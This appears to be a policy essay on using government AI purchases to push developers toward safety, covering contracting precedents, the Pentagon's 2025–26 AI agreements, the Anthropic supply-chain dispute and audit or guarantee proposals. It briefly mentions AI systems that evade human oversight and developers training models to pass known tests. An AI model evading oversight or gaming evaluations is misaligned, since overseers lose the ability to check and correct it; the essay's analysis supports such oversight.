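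Other estimates are smaller. Kurtulus (2015), in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, compared contractors with other firms from 1973 to 2003. The contractors' gains were fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s and slowed substantially afterwards. According to the Richmond Fed, a 2016 article by Kurtulus put the increase in the Black share at less than 0.1 percentage points. Miller objects that comparing contractors with noncontractors hides the effect on former contractors, which count as noncontractors even if the rules still influence their hiring. This problem probably explains some of the difference between the estimates.

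Checking whether contractors comply seems to have helped. Leonard's *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment* covers more than 68,000 workplaces between 1974 and 1980 and finds that government compliance reviews were effective, even though officials didn't target them well. *Government Contracting and Wage Compliance* similarly finds that firms underpay their workers less after winning government contracts, especially where the government can monitor the firms more closely. This is compatible with GAO's findings on service workers, because contractors can improve on average while many still break the law.

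If AI developers respond in the same way, a condition's effects could outlast the contract. A developer that hires security staff or builds better testing tools to win a contract may well keep them. It is less likely to keep delaying models for extra months of testing, because each new delay costs money. Better screening of job applicants, by contrast, can be useful to an employer whether or not the government requires it.

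The hiring rules were less durable than their effects. President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 in January 2025. The new order requires contractors to certify that they have no diversity programs that violate anti-discrimination law, and it links that certification to liability under the False Claims Act. A president can thus replace a condition set by executive order with a nearly opposite one. Safety conditions would be more secure in a law, which would give developers more reason to make long-term investments to meet them.

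### Suppliers the government can't replace

The Corps of Engineers can usually choose among many construction companies, but the Navy buys ships from a handful of shipyards. Often only one of them can build a particular class, so many Navy contracts involve little or no competition. GAO notes that officials don't have to compare bidders' past performance in a purchase without competition. They may then consider safety only when deciding whether the company is "responsible".

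Regulators initially proposed $717,000 in safety penalties for a business owned by the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, according to the Center for American Progress Action Fund. Huntington Ingalls won about $49.4 billion in federal contracts from 2013 to 2020. Excluding it would have left the Navy with very few warship suppliers. A supplier in that position has little reason to fear exclusion, even if its contract includes that penalty.

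A smaller penalty can be more effective because the buyer is more willing to impose it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution costs a supplier $2 million. Exclusion would cost the supplier $100 million, but the buyer would impose it only 1 percent of the time, so the expected penalty for skipping the precaution is $1 million, less than the precaution costs. If the buyer instead deducted $5 million 60 percent of the time, the expected penalty would be $3 million, enough to make the precaution worthwhile for the supplier.

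The penalty can't be too small either. In this example, a deduction of less than about $3.3 million would be cheaper for the supplier than taking the precaution. OSHA's fines for the large defense contractors may well have been too low in this sense.

Most of the programs that Mitch and colleagues reviewed increase penalties in steps. A company that fails an assessment usually gets a deadline and a plan to fix the problem. Fines are higher for more serious or repeated violations, and regulators generally save the harshest measures for violations that are serious, repeated or willful. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can change or suspend a plant's license before revoking it, and it publishes its enforcement actions, which adds public pressure.

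Exclusion can also be temporary and conditional. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012. It lifted the suspension in 2014, when BP accepted a five-year agreement that required safety and ethics improvements and annual independent audits. The government could then buy from BP again, and it had the audits, which it would not have gained by letting the suspension run out.

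Graduated penalties work best when small failures come before large ones. In AI, the first serious violation might be the theft of a powerful model, which a deduction from the next payment would not reverse. For such dangers, an agency would need something like the Corps of Engineers' power to stop unsafe work immediately. The agency could suspend payments and its use of a model until the developer fixed the problem, without banning the company.

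A government buying AI is not yet in the Navy's position. The Pentagon has already excluded one leading developer, Anthropic, though over limits on military use rather than poor precautions. Agencies would benefit from agreeing on the penalties and keeping a second supplier in use before they depend on one company's models.

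## What the AI contracts of 2025 and 2026 promise and require

The Pentagon's agreements with AI developers offer little guaranteed demand and few safety conditions. They commit the government to very small sums, and the terms that caused a public fight concerned what the military may do with the models, not how carefully the developers build them.

### Small sums under high ceilings

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) gives a ceiling of $200 million for each company.

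The Pentagon obligated about 1 percent of the contracts' ceilings. The U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists $1,999,998 each for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase, which is apparently part of xAI, and mentions no guaranteed minimum. OpenAI had received the same amount a month earlier. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had given OpenAI another year to finish and raised the recorded value of its award by one dollar, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts.

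These records leave out some money. The military also uses Anthropic's model, Claude, through software from the defense contractor Palantir, and those payments fall under other contracts. The Pentagon also later added work to the 2025 agreements and may have added money.

Even the ceilings are small compared with the developers' revenue. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $10 billion in June 2025. At that rate, OpenAI earned $2 million in less than two hours. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was on track to earn at least $18 billion in 2026, or about $2 million an hour.

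Sums like these can't pay for long safety delays. Suppose a developer with $18 billion in annual revenue loses 5 percent of its sales while it delays a new model, or about $2.5 million a day. The developer would rather give up $2 million than wait one day to meet a safety condition. If the Pentagon guaranteed the full $200 million, and the work itself cost nothing, the money would cover a delay of about 80 days.

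Other federal AI contracts show a similar gap between what agencies may spend and what they have committed. Brookings, a research institute, found that agencies had obligated $17 million of a potential $2.2 billion under new AI contracts for information services, and $366 million of a potential $1.9 billion under those for professional and technical services.

The main value of the 2025 agreements may be the later contracts they make possible. If an agency held a competition for a prototype and the prototype succeeded, federal law allows it to award a production contract without another competition. The developers could therefore hope for much larger orders, like the defense contractors that Belenzon and Cioaca studied. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI won new agreements to put their models on classified networks. The Pentagon kept three of the four companies it started with, so the contest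 was less dangerous than one with a single winner, at least according to the race models.

### Guarantees for chips and data centers

No government is publicly known to have promised to buy a minimum amount from a frontier developer. Britain has offered something close to a purchase guarantee, but for AI chips. In November 2025 it announced an advance market commitment (AMC) of up to £100 million, under which the government would be the first customer for British start-ups' chips that met a performance standard.

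Chips suit an AMC better than models do. Engineers can measure how fast a chip runs a given model and how much electricity it uses, so the government can say in advance what it will pay for. A start-up with no other customers also has more reason to fear hold-up than OpenAI does. But the British commitment sets a performance standard, so it won't show whether a guarantee can carry a safety condition.

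In the same month, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a government guarantee could help finance the company's computing power. OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing power over eight years, 7,000 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Her remark started a debate about federal backing for the company, and after criticism she said that OpenAI was not seeking a guarantee. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout and said that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place.

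Friar was talking about a loan guarantee, under which the government repays a company's lenders if the company can't. Unlike a demand guarantee, it doesn't commit the government to buying anything. It makes borrowing cheaper and so lowers the cost of computing power, which can either raise or lower safety in the model of Jensen and colleagues. A loan guarantee also has a drawback for safety, since lenders who expect the government to repay them have less reason to worry about a developer that takes large risks.

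OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, but that he could imagine governments buying large amounts of computing power for their own use. A binding promise to buy computing power would be a demand guarantee. The government could set aside some of that power for safety tests, but it would also be paying for data centers that might later train more capable models.

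### What the four companies agreed to do

The public knows some of the Pentagon's terms because a news organization sued for them. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, describes more than 400 pages of records on the four agreements. The government had redacted parts of many pages.

The agreements cover much more than software sales. The companies promised access to their best language models and briefings on the models' performance, potential uses and possible improvements. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on military missions, threats and its plans for AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would take part in exercises that simulate real situations. Google would also run seminars on responsible use of AI and brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

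All four companies agreed to a term that comes fairly close to a safety condition. They would hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict dangers from upcoming AI models. According to the contracts, the developers have advanced methods for this and can help the Pentagon "to avoid strategic surprise and to mitigate the associated risks".

Such forecasts are useful to a buyer, and developers usually learn about a new ability first. But The Intercept describes no duty to delay or change a model because of a forecast. A company could predict a serious danger, brief the government and still release the model on schedule.

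Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to letting companies report on their own products at all and wants independent assessments instead. She told The Intercept that developers' forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to emphasize risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The record of self-certification in defense cybersecurity supports the need for outside checks, though an outside assessor would still need information from the developer to know where to look.

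Two documents in the records also indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon told The Intercept that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. That may well be true, since negotiators often drop proposed terms. The drafts are still evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, and its public policy by then was consistent with that request.

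OpenAI's amended agreement of February 27, 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combat commands. It also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the records for Google or xAI, but it was still waiting for their agreements covering classified networks. The section's absence is therefore weak evidence about whether those companies kept any oversight of their own.

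### "Any lawful use"

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set the Pentagon's main policy on contract terms in a memo on AI strategy issued January 9, 2026. He instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Under such a term, a developer can't forbid any military use of its AI that the law allows.

Hegseth's memo went further than contract language, with an instruction to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Tillipman, a procurement scholar, reads this instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as written rules, including a model's training to refuse certain requests. The memo also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably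 a model does what people intend.

The General Services Administration (GSA) then proposed a similar rule for the civilian agencies it buys for. Its draft clause would bar an AI system from refusing to produce data or analysis "based on the Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies".

This wording could weaken some precautions against severe harm. A developer might train a model to refuse questions about making a dangerous virus, even though no law requires this. The refusal limits what a customer can do with the model, but it also protects outsiders if a government account is stolen or an employee turns malicious. The draft clause, as Tillipman quotes it, would treat the refusal like any other company policy.

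Agencies have a legitimate complaint about refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Presumably a public health agency has good reasons to ask things that a safeguard for the general public should block. Anthropic and its partners then arranged access that suited the agency's work and expertise. Giving trusted users a less restricted version solved the problem without removing the safeguard for everyone else.

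### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic's rules for defense users already allowed things it prohibited elsewhere, such as some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these two prohibitions for some time. It cleared Anthropic for classified work after 18 months of vetting, and it signed the $200 million agreement while the prohibitions were in force.

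In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon insisted on permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, exchanged drafts for three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

Anthropic had a different reason for each prohibition. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. A better model could make that prohibition unnecessary. With mass surveillance, the risk was that Claude might be too effective. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit.

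The Pentagon worried that a model might stop working after a commander had built an operation around it. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Pentagon could call the company to ask for an exception. An officer under missile attack can't wait for an answer. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which made him wonder whether the company might cut off its software. Amodei told the Pentagon before the relationship ended that Anthropic did not object to that use.

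The other concern was public control of military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over the armed forces and said that such decisions belonged to the president and the American people. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues this more calmly for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks the Pentagon needs certainty from a supplier that missions depend on.

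This argument has force because voters can replace a president but not a company's board, and another developer might use the same power to block operations that most voters support. But it is a better reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere than to punish a company for declining. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many to choose from.

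On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defense work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that Claude is essential to it.

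Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its own offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

Fortune considered the lost contract a minor blow and the threat to Anthropic's other business a larger concern. In court, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic still refused the condition. If a developer will risk that much over a condition it dislikes, a government can't assume that a few hundred million dollars will persuade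 a developer to accept a costly safety condition.

The Pentagon acted unusually quickly for a government agency, excluding Anthropic within days of the company's refusal to change a contract. Labor officials seldom barred employers that underpaid service workers. The Pentagon cared much more about the term in dispute, and it believed it had replacements. Moving off Claude was still slow. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

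### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | District court in California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on defense purchases | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was it unlawful retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
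| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing it. The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. But by then neither side disputed that Anthropic couldn't reach a model once the military had installed it. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic would have to train a new version, which the Pentagon could test before using. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to understand.

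The government's conduct also counted against it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that the company didn't meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

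The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, read the 2018 law more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior through training. The judges reasoned that the Pentagon was little protected by being able to keep using an old version, because it would need new ones.

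The majority also rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. At the May hearing, two of the judges had emphasized how unpredictable AI models are. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

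Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at subversion and deception, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

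Both rulings can stand because the laws define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the law with the narrower definition. Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law, and Lin's decision against the government's wider measures was still in effect after the appeals ruling.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

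Both decisions leave a government some room to impose safety conditions. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so it could presumably decline to buy from a developer that refused a safety test. Under the broad reading of the 2018 law, the Pentagon could perhaps also exclude a developer that guarded its models badly, since a thief or saboteur could tamper with them. Such an exclusion would be closer to the law's original purpose than the dispute with Anthropic was.

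The same reading could also discourage precautions. If a company's motive doesn't matter, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in one model and trains the next to refuse related requests might worry that the Pentagon will call this manipulation. The majority was dealing with an open dispute over contract terms, so courts may not extend its reasoning that far. But a developer that does a lot of business with the government would have reason to ask its lawyers before adding the safeguard.

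### OpenAI's version of the limits

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks hours after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. Altman later called the deal "rushed". OpenAI said it had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The disclosed terms reconcile these limits with the Pentagon's policy by permitting any lawful use and then referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and weapons. OpenAI says the agreement refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so that a later change wouldn't loosen the limits.

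Employees at OpenAI and Google publicly supported Anthropic, and some users boycotted OpenAI. By March 2 Altman had announced amendments. Under the new text, the military may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, wouldn't use the service without a new agreement.

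Tillipman finds two weak points in the amended sentence. The reference to applicable laws may mean that the sentence forbids only what the law, as the government interprets it, already forbids. And the word "intentionally" could exempt surveillance that happens as a by-product. Suppose an analyst asks the model to summarize thousands of intercepted foreign messages, and the summary includes details about Americans. The Pentagon could say it never intended to monitor those people. A definition of domestic surveillance that covered such results would fix much of this second weakness.

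OpenAI relies more on technical controls than on this wording. It says its models run only in the cloud, that it controls access and monitoring, and that it can update the filters that detect forbidden uses. Staff with security clearances are also involved. Such controls can stop misuse as it happens, which a contract can't. But OpenAI hasn't explained what happens if a filter blocks something that "any lawful use" would permit. Altman told employees he hoped good models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

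On these accounts, OpenAI has more technical power to interrupt the military's work than Anthropic had. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down an installed model, and its two limits were only contract terms. If the Pentagon had mainly feared a sudden loss of service, OpenAI's arrangement should have troubled it more. The more important difference seems to be who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted its own prohibitions, while OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the government applies.

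### Who decides what a contract means

Tillipman argues more broadly that contracts are a poor substitute for public law on military AI. Part of the problem is that the July 2025 awards were other transaction agreements, which agencies often use for prototypes and which lie outside the standard federal procurement rules. Those rules supply ready-made clauses and a process for settling disputes. Under these agreements, the parties have only the protections they negotiated, and a company in a hurry may negotiate few.

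Remedies also come late. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that thinks an agency has broken the terms usually has to keep working and make a claim afterwards, normally for money. A decision can take months or years, so if the military had used a model for surveillance that the contract prohibited, the surveillance would be long over by then. A developer could try to end the agreement instead, but that would withdraw the model from good uses as well as bad ones, and the Washington Post report suggests that the government might not let the developer leave.

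Intermediaries make enforcement harder still. When the military uses a model through Palantir's software, some of the limits on its use may be in a private contract between Palantir and the developer. The developer may have no direct claim against the agency and no way to know how the agency is using the model. The Intercept reports that after a US strike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Amodei said he didn't know whether Claude had been used in it.

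In the meantime, the government acts on its own reading of the contract. Officials decide whether a use is lawful, and usually nobody else can object before it happens. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should settle questions such as domestic surveillance and lethal targeting, because a contract binds only its parties, who can rewrite it privately. OpenAI's amendments support her point. The company improved its terms within days under public pressure, and a later administration could ask to reverse the amendments just as quickly.

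Much of this works differently for a safety condition, because the government would be imposing the limit instead of accepting it. The government can refuse to pay until a developer has passed a test, and it can terminate the contract for convenience without proving a breach. A developer that objected would have to wait for a court to rule. An other transaction agreement might even help, since the parties can include an independent assessor or staged payments without fitting them into standard clauses.

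However, because the government controls how the contract is interpreted, it could also excuse a failed test when it badly wanted the model. The developer wouldn't complain, and people outside the contract generally couldn't enforce it. For example, the government kept paying Emergent despite warnings about its vaccine plant. Tillipman's case for legislation, which concerns limits on the military, is therefore relevant to safety conditions too.

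### Conditions follow the buyer's aims

The Pentagon can enforce a condition when it chooses to. Anthropic spent 18 months on vetting before it could do classified work, and Claude had to pass security reviews before agencies could use it with sensitive data. The Pentagon and cloud providers also test each new version before approving it for use. Developers accept these requirements because they can't sell to the military without meeting them. The requirements mainly protect the government's own secrets and make sure the product works for its staff.

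The Pentagon fought hardest for terms that served its other aims, freedom of action and speed. Hegseth set a deadline for removing limits on lawful use and accepted imperfect alignment in order to move faster. None of the terms made public so far ties a developer's payment to testing for dangerous abilities, protecting its commercial models from theft or delaying a risky release. The blacked-out pages may contain such terms. But a large guarantee based on the priorities in the January memo would probably have rewarded early delivery and few refusals.

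Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how the military would use a finished model, so their dispute shows little about whether developers changed their safety precautions in response to the contracts. A company could take or neglect precautions such as testing its models thoroughly, protecting them from theft and holding back a dangerous one, whether it accepted every lawful military use or refused all weapons work. The sums were also probably too small to change these precautions much.

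The two kinds of safety overlap where a model's safeguards work by refusing requests, and government pressure could do damage there. The pressure could also discourage warnings from developers. Anthropic told its customer that its product wasn't ready for a particular use, as a careful supplier should, and lost the customer, so other developers may now hesitate to do the same.

Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. That competition makes it hard for any one developer to insist on limits. It would equally help a government that wanted more precautions, because a developer that refused a safety test would risk losing business to a rival willing to take it.

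## Proposals for tying AI purchases to safety

Several researchers and advocacy groups have proposed that governments use their purchases to make AI developers more careful. Most of the proposals would require developers to pass an audit or a safety test before selling to an agency, but wouldn't guarantee any orders in return.

### Tests and audits before a sale

In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged President Trump to require large AI developers to complete a government evaluation and receive approval for release before they could get federal contracts. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop the tests, which would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and perhaps other dangers such as AI systems that evade human oversight. CAISI already reviews some models under voluntary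 agreements, according to Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026). The main change would be that a large developer that failed the evaluation could not get federal contracts.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying more on private auditors, who would see confidential information, check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with relevant standards. An agency buying AI would specify how thorough the audit must be, which risks it must cover and what qualifications the auditors need. The requirements would be strictest in areas such as health and defense.

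Brundage and colleagues also want agencies to require insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from ordinary policies, so a developer may have less cover than its customers assume. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to ask for an audit first. But Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mostly with the everyday risks of using AI systems. The risks of developing a new frontier model are too uncertain for an insurer to price well.

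They don't think procurement is enough, because some frontier developers sell nothing to government, and insurers, investors and business customers may not demand enough audits to make up for that. They see purchasing rules as a middle option between doing nothing and requiring audits of the whole industry.

Armed forces want AI quickly, but military purchases can take many years. The US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011. An AI model would have been obsolete long before then. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that armed forces can buy faster without dropping their safeguards if they build those safeguards into the purchase from the start. Before inviting bids, armed forces should ask whether they need AI for the task at all, and publish the error rates they will accept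 and the tests they will run. Suppliers could then design for those requirements instead of rebuilding a finished product. Armed forces would also need their own experts, or outside evaluators they trust, to test suppliers' claims.

This is sensible advice, but Goussac and Boulanin had difficulty establishing how governments that have sped up their purchasing are keeping their commitments to responsible AI. Their proposal mostly concerns whether a military system is reliable and lawful to use, so an army could follow all of it and still buy from a developer that guards its models badly.

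### Certification in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting careful developers from lawsuits. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. Victims couldn't sue a certified developer for harm that a customer caused by misusing its model. The protection wouldn't apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from its own use of the model.

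Ball thinks courts are a poor place to set safety standards for AI. Judges and juries would write the rules one case at a time, without expertise, and roughly half the money in such lawsuits goes to lawyers and other costs. He also compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators don't have to compensate the victims of telephone fraud.

The reward costs the government no money and would be worth most to developers with many users. But lawsuits also give developers a reason to be careful, so certifiers have to encourage more care than the lawsuits they replace. In the earlier race example, a developer gained 14 from haste after 10 of expected accident losses. Suppose the 14 already accounts for lawsuits over misuse, which cost a careful developer 6 and a hasty one 10. If the certifier approves only careful developers, the gain from haste falls to 8, because only a hasty developer still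 pays for lawsuits. If the certifier approves everyone, the gain rises to 18.

Ball anticipates that developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. If the government revoked a certifier's license for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong, so developers would have a reason to avoid careless certifiers. But the threat may be too severe to be believable. If most frontier developers used the same certifier, revoking its license would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and agencies already hesitate to bar a single contractor.

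Representative Sam Liccardo has previewed a bill that would offer a similar bargain. CAISI would identify models that meet the industry's best safety practices, and their developers would gain protection from state liability law, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad legal protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

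### The missing advance market commitment

No government or research organization appears to have published a detailed plan for an advance market commitment (AMC) for safe AI models. The essay *Pulling on AI Safety with Money* reports finding "practically nothing" on pull funding for AI safety. A few short essays mention AMCs for safety tools or secure computing clusters, but none gives a specification, a price or a way to judge the results.

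In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney suggests an AMC for devices that would let a data center run existing AI models but not train new ones. A buyer could promise to purchase a set number of them. The devices are well suited to an AMC because engineers can describe in detail what they have to do. Delaney doubts that anyone could write an equally precise specification for a solution to the alignment problem.

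Vague criteria can also deter suppliers. *Pulling on AI Safety with Money* recounts an XPRIZE contest in which several teams met the objective criteria, but the judges withheld the grand prize on subjective grounds. A developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on precautions would fear the same treatment.

Advance market commitments are rare in other fields too. The Center for Global Development blames their high cost, the time it takes to design them and the small number of institutions that can run them.

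The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* proposes a different reward for secure data centers. The US government would help finance power plants and speed up permits for very large AI data centers, and in return developers would have to protect their models against foreign spies. The institute argues that developers underinvest in security because they are racing each other, and a company that spent enough to stop the best Chinese hackers might fall behind. Linking security to electricity, which every developer needs, would remove much of that disadvantage. The deal would make models harder to steal, but faster construction would also let developers train more powerful ones sooner.

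### What a developer would have to pass

A purchase guarantee with safety conditions would need many clauses, each with a drawback. Suppose a government promises up to four developers $500 million a year each for three years, and in return all its agencies can use their models. The fee doesn't depend on how much the agencies use the models or when new ones come out. These terms are invented to make it easier to see what each clause would do.

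To qualify, a developer would have to complete a set of tests for dangerous abilities and show that its safeguards are adequate for whatever the tests find. Without an agreed test, officials could call any model safe, or refuse to pay for one they no longer wanted. But developers will train their models to pass a test they know about, and a test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. The contract could state the results a developer must achieve and allow the assessor to choose and change the test questions.

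The government also has to decide whether the test covers only the model it buys or the whole company. If it covers only one model, a developer could take great care with that model and neglect the rest. Even a model that a developer uses only internally can cause harm or be stolen. Models also change too often to be a good unit for regulation. Ball notes that developers update them almost weekly. He also notes that rules based on model size did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from additional training late in the process.

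A developer may object that an agency buying a chatbot should not inspect its entire research program. That objection is stronger after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because officials could use inspection findings as leverage in an unrelated disagreement. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that an agency's reviewers should recuse themselves while the agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. The government could also limit whole-company inspections to a few subjects, such as security, dangerous experiments and how the company decides to release a model.

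An independent assessor would decide whether the developer had passed, as an outside committee did for the pneumococcal vaccine. This would stop the developer from grading itself and the agency from excusing a failure to save time. But qualified people are hard to find. Most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, as Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out. An assessor that hires them gains expertise, but some may own shares in their former employer or hope to return.

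Ball would consider making such staff sell their shares and limiting the proportion who come from the industry. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and training academics to do some of the work. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. These measures would take time to set up, so for the first few years the government would probably have to choose between assessors with close ties to the industry and assessors who know less than the people they are checking.

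### When the government would pay

The developer would receive nothing until it passed. The best argument for this clause is that the government paid Emergent despite repeated bad inspections. Later payment would be hard on a small company without savings, but a frontier developer can usually borrow or raise money from investors.

A more serious problem is that a passing result soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The contract could therefore split the yearly fee into monthly payments of about $42 million, which would stop whenever the assessment was no longer valid. A major new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. Developers would find this less secure than a single yearly payment, and frequent reviews might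 delay harmless updates. The assessor would need to define in advance which changes are too small to require a review.

Any developer that qualified within the first 18 months would receive the same fee, up to the limit of four, so the contract wouldn't give developers a bonus for skipping tests to finish first. The government might object that it wants the best model now and would be paying some companies for arriving late. The clause can't stop developers from racing for commercial customers. If more than four developers could qualify, they might also race for the four places, so the government would have to raise the limit or divide the money among all who passed.

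The government would keep at least two suppliers in regular use so that it could suspend one without shutting down its services. NASA's experience with Boeing shows that a buyer that badly wants a second supplier may approve one that isn't ready. To prevent this, the government could leave the second place empty until another company qualified. In the meantime, it would depend on a single company and would find it hard to stop that company's payments.

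### What would happen after a failure

Developers would have to report serious incidents and near misses, including those involving unreleased models. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports this point by citing an April 2026 incident in which unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Tests before release would not have caught such a failure.

A developer may conceal an incident if reporting it leads to a penalty. Suppose a developer loses $10 million if it reports an incident and $100 million if it conceals the incident and the government finds out. Reporting then saves the developer money, on average, only if the chance of discovery is above 10 percent. The government could raise that chance by paying whistleblowers, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, or it could waive the penalty for incidents that developers report promptly and fix.

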